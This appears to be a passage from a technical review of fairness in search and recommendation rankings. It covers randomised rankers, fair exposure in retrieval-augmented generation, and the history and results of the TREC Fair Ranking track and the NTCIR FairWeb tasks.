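Diaz and colleagues concede that the effect of randomisation on user satisfaction was an open question. They cite *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), which tested how much randomness people would accept from a film recommender. In the experiment, described in Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, more than 600 people chose a film with the help of a panel of five recommendations, where anywhere from zero to five were random. One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the panel. With three or more, people rated the panel lower and interacted with the recommendations much less.

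Search users also seem to tolerate changes low on the page. Han, Shah and Saelid (2021), in *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, showed 111 people pairs of pages, one from Bing and one in which lower-ranked results on a less common subtopic replaced three of the top ten. People chose the Bing page 53.3% of the time. They chose it 56.6% of the time when the replacements were in the top five, and half the time when they were in the bottom five. The statistical test treats all 2,134 choices as independent, although each person made about 20, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

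Completely shuffling results lowers satisfaction. In *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), average satisfaction was 0.79 for original result lists and 0.65 for the same results in random order. Even so, people preferred the random order in almost 15% of comparisons.

Equal expected exposure requires reordering items of equal relevance, which none of these three experiments tested. They brought in random or lower-ranked items, or shuffled good results with bad ones. Swapping equally relevant items does not make the results worse for the user, but real systems only estimate relevance, so some swaps will promote a worse item. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) comes closer to this situation, because its method randomises according to how unsure the system is about each item's merit. In a field test at the KDD conference in 2020, half the attendees who used a paper recommender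 got rankings modified to be fairer to the papers, and the loss in usefulness was small.

A randomised ranker can perform well on average and still give one person a poor list. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (Ganguly, 2026) studies how much a single random draw can change the quality of a list. The risk is greatest when a relevant document starts near the top. For example, a list of 20 documents with one relevant document can be scored as 1 divided by that document's position. Moving the document to a random new position changes the score by an average of 0.86 if it started first and 0.12 if it started tenth.

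Ganguly tested a similar formula on three stochastic systems from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking track, using ten lists per query to predict the risk in the remaining lists. The formula gave a good upper limit for the many small changes but often underestimated the largest ones, which are the ones a user would notice.

The burden may also fall unevenly. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that people with short or unstable histories on a recommender reach their limit for unfamiliar items sooner, so the same amount of novelty burdens them more. And people may not notice the benefit. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, describes a study of a film recommender that favoured low-budget films more than usual. Users reported noticing the improvement in fairness only when an explanation pointed it out.

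Diaz and colleagues suggested studying the cumulative effects of randomisation. The film and Bing experiments each lasted a single sitting, so they cannot show whether people tire of results that change order between searches.

### Sampling and storage

Diaz and colleagues also concede that stochastic rankers make shared evaluations such as TREC harder to run, because organisers must either query each ranker directly or store many sampled rankings from it. The 440 Robust runs amount to about 110,000 lists at one list per query, and would amount to 5.5 million at 50 per query.

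Using fewer samples makes rankers look less fair than they are. In the four-paper example, a single sample from the ideal ranker is a fixed list with a loss of 0.133, although the ranker's true loss is 0. With *N* samples, the measured loss averages 0.133/*N*, which is 0.013 for ten samples and 0.003 for 50. In the 2022 TREC task that Ganguly used, each system supplied 100 lists per query.

A live system avoids most of this work because it draws only one ranking for each search, and with Gumbel noise a draw takes little longer than an ordinary sort. Evaluation takes much more work when every sampled list has to be read.

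### Ranking for a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds documents and usually passes only the top few to a language model, which reads them to write an answer. If eight documents are equally useful and the system always passes on the same five, the other three have no chance of influencing an answer or being cited.

Kim and Diaz (2024), at Carnegie Mellon, applied expected exposure to this problem in *Towards Fair RAG*. They replaced relevance to a human reader with usefulness to the language model, counting a document as useful if giving it to the model on its own improves the answer. Their browsing model gives an exposure of 1 to each of the top five documents and 0 to the rest, so each of the eight useful documents has a target of 5/8.

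They combined three retrievers with four language models from the Flan family to make twelve systems. They tested these on the seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark for personalised answers, using Plackett-Luce sampling at four levels of randomness and 100 rankings per query. They report detailed results for two tasks, classifying academic papers and generating text from news articles.

When rankings were only slightly randomised (disparity between 80% and 100% of its maximum), average answer quality matched or beat that of the fixed ranking in 20 of 24 cases. Only three of the gains were statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that mild randomisation did no harm. When rankings were close to fully random, quality fell significantly in 21 of the 24 cases. Kim and Diaz suggest that shuffling sometimes helps because it removes a distracting document or brings in a useful one that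 the retriever had ranked too low.

The benchmark favoured shuffling. In the news task, 31% of documents were useful, a far higher share than in ordinary search, so a random replacement was often useful. Newer models accept much longer inputs and may attend unequally to different parts of them, which the browsing model does not account for.

Kim and Diaz also checked which documents supported the final answers by having a second model judge whether each document implied the answer. Fairer retrieval generally led to fairer use of sources, but the answers drew on fewer of the retrieved documents. They warn that if providers earn money when a system uses their documents, randomisation could lead to payments for irrelevant ones.

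Randomisation of this kind does not correct an imbalance between groups that is already in the scores. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to name notable people in various fields, using Wikipedia biographies split evenly between women and men. Women received 12.5% of the exposure under ordinary retrieval and 9.4% under Kim and Diaz's method, a difference that was not significant. A ranker designed for gender parity raised women's share to 52.3%, but the share of people the model cited correctly from the documents fell from 86.5% to 61.0%. The study is small, with one language model and 80 trials per ranker, but the result fits the design of the method, which spreads exposure according to score and does not use gender.

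## The TREC Fair Ranking track, 2019 to 2022

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) every year. In each track, the organisers publish a task and a dataset, research teams submit their systems' results, and all submissions are scored the same way, often with labels from NIST's assessors. The Fair Ranking track, which began in 2019, scored systems on fairness as well as relevance. NIST's *Overview* of the first year lists Biega and Diaz of Microsoft Research Montréal, Ekstrand, and Sebastian Kohlmeier of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence as coordinators. The data came from Semantic Scholar, the institute's academic search engine.

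The same four ran the track in 2020 with Sergey Feldman, also of the Allen Institute. By then NIST listed Diaz under the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, Mila's former name. Ekstrand stayed for 2021 and 2022, running the track with Raj, Graham McDonald of the University of Glasgow and Isaac Johnson of the Wikimedia Foundation. The track had no organiser from Microsoft in those two years.

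### 2019: academic papers and hidden groups

*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a reranking task. For each query, teams reordered a short list of papers that Semantic Scholar had already shown to its users. The organisers built five sequences of 25,000 searches from 635 distinct queries. Popular queries came up many times, and a system could order the papers differently each time.

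A paper counted as relevant if at least one person had clicked on it for that query. In the browsing model, a user goes on to the next paper with probability 0.5 after an irrelevant paper and 0.15 after a relevant one. The organisers scored fairness by adding up exposure and relevance over all the searches and comparing each group's share of the two. The unfairness score is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between these shares. For example, if authors in developing economies have 20% of the relevance but 15% of the exposure, the gap is 0.05 for both groups, and the score is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071.

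Teams did not know which author groups the organisers would use until they had submitted their runs. They had only an example grouping, based on how many of an author's papers had at least ten citations. The organisers hoped that withholding the groups would lead to systems that were fair under any grouping. They then scored the runs under two groupings. The first divided authors by whether they worked in an advanced or a developing economy, as classified by the International Monetary Fund. The second used four bands of the h-index, the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

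Five teams submitted 15 runs. These five runs show how much the order changed:

| Run | Utility (higher is better) | Unfairness by country income (place) | Unfairness by h-index (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uognleDivAAsp | 0.5612 | 0.0059 (1st) | 0.0585 (7th) |
| QUARTZ-e0.00500 | 0.6239 | 0.0191 (2nd) | 0.1112 (15th) |
| fair_random | 0.5476 | 0.0326 (4th) | 0.0405 (1st) |
| MacEwanBase | 0.6194 | 0.0770 (14th) | 0.0476 (4th) |
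| uognleMaxUtil | 0.6741 | 0.0799 (15th) | 0.0656 (8th) |

The University of Padova's six QUARTZ runs used a statistical test of whether the mix of author groups looked fair. They took the bottom six places by h-index. The run that came last by h-index was second by country income, so a developer who had tested the system only on countries would have thought it one of the fairest.

The run that placed best overall, fair_random, shuffled the papers. It had the lowest utility, though still 81% of the highest. Shuffling gives each group a share of exposure roughly equal to its share of the papers on the list, which was probably close to its share of the clicks. When a list has only a few papers, even a random order often puts a relevant one near the top. Biega and colleagues warned that reranking so few documents might be a trivial fairness problem.

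The Glasgow team planned to compare two runs, uognleSgbrFair, which it described as favouring fairness, and uognleSgbrUtil, which it described as favouring utility, but their scores are identical throughout. Both files have the same checksum in *Runs*, NIST's list of submissions, so the team appears to have submitted one file twice.

Biega and colleagues acknowledged the data's limitations. A click shows that a paper looked promising, but the paper may not have been useful. The track was also meant to counter the advantage of well-known researchers and institutions, but searchers are likely to click on familiar names. A system could therefore match exposure to clicks and still favour famous authors. Because the pool held only papers that Semantic Scholar had placed near the top, rerankers could not promote good papers that the search engine had ranked lower.

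NIST's assessors looked up where each author worked, but only 2,866 of the 5,620 papers ended up with labels. The organisers had excluded papers with more than 25 authors, and a bug removed some with fewer. Other papers had no accessible copy or gave too little information about affiliations. The organisers did not know whether missing labels were more common for some groups than others.

The track's organizers considered grouping authors by gender, as many papers on fair ranking do. But no existing dataset recorded the authors' gender identities, and releasing new labels would have raised ethical and privacy problems. Institutional prestige was also difficult to use because the standard classification of universities covers only the United States.

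### 2020: one query at a time

Diaz and colleagues objected to adding up exposure over many queries, as the 2019 score did. In 2020 the organisers switched to expected exposure and scored each query separately. Each run contained 100 rankings for each of 200 queries. The organisers compared each group's expected exposure with its exposure under the ideal ranker, and averaged the resulting loss over the queries.

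They also began weighting clicks to account for the position at which people had seen each paper. A second task asked teams to retrieve 100 papers from the whole corpus, so they could find papers that the original search engine had ranked low. The hidden grouping was again advanced versus developing economies.

Six teams submitted 28 runs, including 23 for reranking, with reranking losses from 0.428 to 1.067. A team called NLE took the first five places by randomising rankings based on the papers' text, sometimes adjusting them towards a target split between groups. In the *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, the organisers attributed NLE's lead mainly to low disparity. The top runs all produced several orderings per query and used outside data, such as word embeddings (numerical representations of words) trained on Bing's corpus. Because they did both, the results cannot show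 how much of the gain came from varying the order.

Adjusting for groups did not always help. Judging by the run names, one team submitted plain BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, and versions reweighted to match group targets estimated from Google Scholar. Plain BM25 had a lower loss than the reweighted versions in both tasks, with 0.875 against 0.895 or more for reranking and 0.748 against 0.769 or more for retrieval. Labels also remained a problem because only 2,114 of the 4,693 papers in the reranking lists had annotations.

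### 2021 and 2022: Wikipedia articles for editors

The track's last two editions used Wikipedia. WikiProjects are groups of volunteers who maintain articles on a subject, such as agriculture or baseball. Their editors cannot improve every article, so a search tool that lists articles that need work influences which ones get better. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, wanted articles about different places and people to have a fair chance of improvement. In the monograph's terms, the track now concerned fairness to subjects instead of providers.

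The change of data made gender usable as an attribute, because Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, already recorded a gender for 99.98% of the people with biographies. In the 2021 corpus, about 335,000 articles were about women and 1.44 million about men. Teams knew that the organisers would score them on continents, but not that gender was the second attribute.

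Each edition had two tasks. In the single-ranking task, a system produced one long list per query for a WikiProject's coordinator. In the multiple-ranking task, it produced 100 shorter lists per query, as if a different editor ran the search each time. Articles that needed more work counted as more relevant in this task.

For both tasks, the organisers set the target by averaging the mix of groups among relevant articles with the distribution of the world's population for location, and with equality for gender. They compromised because nobody has good data on what the mix would be without bias in Wikipedia or society. If the target had only copied the mix among relevant articles, a system could have scored well by reproducing Wikipedia's own biases. Giving every group the same exposure would have ignored real differences in how often groups are relevant to a topic.

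Suppose 80% of the relevant biographies are about men and 20% are about women. The equality half of the target gives men and women 49.5% each and leaves 1% for other genders. Averaging the two gives about 65% for men and 35% for women, so a fair system would show more women than Wikipedia's coverage implies, but still fewer women than men. For location, the population half gives Asia 60% and Europe 10%. These shares are the same for every query, so they shift the target towards Asia as strongly for baseball as for agriculture. Weighting the two halves equally is also a judgement, and a different weighting could change which system looks fairest.

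For single rankings, the organisers used attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). It adds up each group's exposure in a list, converts the totals to shares, and subtracts from 1 a measure of how far those shares are from the target, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The first two positions each have a weight of 1, the third 0.63 and the fourth 0.5. If two men's biographies come first and two women's follow, the men have 64% of the exposure, almost exactly the target in the example above. The final score is AWRF multiplied by nDCG, a standard measure of how close a list is to the best possible order by relevance.

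For multiple rankings, they used expected exposure loss, computed over groups, with the averaged target. Both overviews misprint the disparity formula as the sum of the target's squared exposures. It should be the sum of the system's squared group exposures, which is the only version that fits the published scores.

### What the Wikipedia runs achieved

In 2021 a Glasgow run with a fairness component won the single-ranking task. It scored 0.83 on AWRF, which measures fairness, and 0.207 on nDCG, which measures relevance. A run from the same team that ranked by relevance alone scored 0.66 and 0.212. The winning run was therefore fairer and almost as relevant, although the confidence intervals for the combined scores overlap.

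The multiple-ranking results were less encouraging. Ekstrand and colleagues report EE-R without the factor of 2 in the earlier definition, so the figures here are double the published ones:

| Run (2021) | Method | EE-D | EE-R | EE-L | 95% interval for EE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUN_task2 | Relevance, group balance and work needed | 4.16 | 19.10 | 14.90 | 12.30–19.95 |
| pl_control_0.6 | Random sampling, corrected for groups' past exposure | 3.27 | 17.62 | 15.50 | 12.55–20.48 |
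| UoGTrRelT2 | Relevance only | 9.46 | 23.66 | 15.65 | 13.06–20.15 |
| PL_IRLab_07 | Plackett-Luce sampling | 1.53 | 10.56 | 20.82 | 16.28–28.09 |
| UoGTrLambT2 | Fairness component with learned weights | 3.46 | 4.49 | 28.82 | 22.80–37.72 |

TKB48, a team at the University of Tsukuba, submitted the winning entry. *TKB48 at TREC 2021 Fairness Ranking Track* (Jin, Joho and Fujita, 2021) describes how the team started from a BM25 ranking and sorted articles into buckets by region. For this task, the team filled the top position in all 100 lists, then the second position in all of them, and so on, choosing the article with the best combined score each time. This varies the lists without random sampling, which the rules allowed.

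NIST's *Runs* for 2021 confirms that the third-place run had no fairness component. Its interval overlaps almost entirely with the winner's, so the results do not show that the winner's extra components helped. Glasgow's four runs with a fairness component took the last four places, with losses of 27.07 to 28.82. The published figures imply that a system returning no articles would have a loss of 29.85. The four Glasgow runs spread exposure more evenly than the relevance-only run, but much less of their exposure matched the target.

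Sparse judging probably contributed to the wide intervals. The assessors judged the first five articles in the first 25 lists of each run, for about three-quarters of the queries. In NIST's *Fair Ranking Track results*, a per-query chart for the relevance-only run appears to cover only 23 queries.

The 2022 edition defined groups by many more attributes. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) lists nine. Besides location and gender, they include a person's occupation, the location of an article's sources, the article's age and popularity, and the first letter of its title, because editors often work through articles alphabetically. The organisers scored systems on combinations of attributes, which could in principle detect the kind of intersectional harm that Crenshaw described. However, there were over 11 million combinations and only about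 6.5 million articles, so many combinations had no articles.

The best of the 11 multiple-ranking runs, from Glasgow, had a loss of 1.123. It used a multi-armed bandit, a method that learns by trial which of several rankings to show next. The relevance-only run came eighth with 2.223, and this time the intervals do not overlap. But because the target is spread over millions of combinations, the relevance term is very small. It ranges from 0.05 to 0.22 across the runs, while disparity ranges from 1.08 to 4.23. Sorting the runs by disparity alone gives the same order as sorting them by loss, and the run with the highest EE-R came tenth. A system that returned nothing would have had a loss of only 0.141. The 2022 ranking therefore mostly shows which systems spread exposure most widely, and is weak evidence of whether the exposure went to the right articles.

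Losses from the two years are not comparable because the groups and the list lengths both changed. In 2022, scoring one attribute at a time changed the order of the runs. For example, the run that came fifth overall was the best when scored only on the first letter of the title.

In the single-ranking task, relevance affected the combined score more than fairness did. AWRF varied only from 0.44 to 0.52 across the 27 runs, while nDCG varied from 0.52 to 0.72. The winning run had the highest nDCG, and a relevance-only run tied for the highest AWRF. At least in this task, a team could do well on the combined score by improving relevance and ignoring fairness.

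### Limits and successors

Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the Wikipedia data covers only some kinds of unfairness. Religion, race and sexuality are harder to record or to turn into a target. Only 74% of people on Wikidata have a country of citizenship, and the missing entries may not be random. The measure of how much work an article needs relies on simple features such as its length and number of images and references. The task also cannot help people who have no article, although deciding who gets one is a major source of bias.

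Few teams took part, with only two entering the multiple-ranking task in 2022, which further limits what the results can show about methods. In every edition, the scores came from a browsing model applied to stored lists, so the track did not test whether real researchers got more readers or neglected articles got more edits.

The track's website shows no edition after 2022. TREC refers readers interested in further work on fair ranking to FairWeb, a task at NTCIR, a similar series of evaluations based in Japan. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, by Tao, Chen and colleagues, describes the first edition, held in 2023. Systems searched 49.8 million web pages for researchers, films and YouTube content. The task defined groups by attributes including a researcher's h-index range, the pronoun in a researcher's official biography, and a film's region of origin.

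FairWeb scores a single list per query, so it doesn't test whether a system shares exposure over repeated searches. Its measure estimates where users will stop reading, then averages the list's usefulness up to that point with how closely its mix of groups matches a target. Most targets give every group an equal share. For pronouns, the target is a third each for "he", "she" and everything else, whatever the mix among relevant researchers. Equal shares avoid copying existing biases, but they are the opposite of the approach in the original expected exposure metric, which bases its target entirely on relevance.

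The second edition, in 2025, added conversational search, where a system answers in dialogue. *Overview of the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task*, by Tao, Sakai and colleagues, reports 23 runs for web search but only four for conversation, one of them from the organisers. In *Evaluating Group Fairness and Relevance in Conversational Search*, Sakai, Tao and Song (2025) propose a new measure for conversations because the first version lacked a clear model of how users behave. The next task the FairWeb organisers announced is about whether answers from retrieval-augmented generation are confident and correct.

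Like Ganguly, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) reused the 2022 data. Their paper, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, compared six rerankers, including some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before judging a document. Reasoning neither improved nor harmed fairness as measured by AWRF. The measure may partly explain this result, since AWRF varied little among the original 2022 runs.
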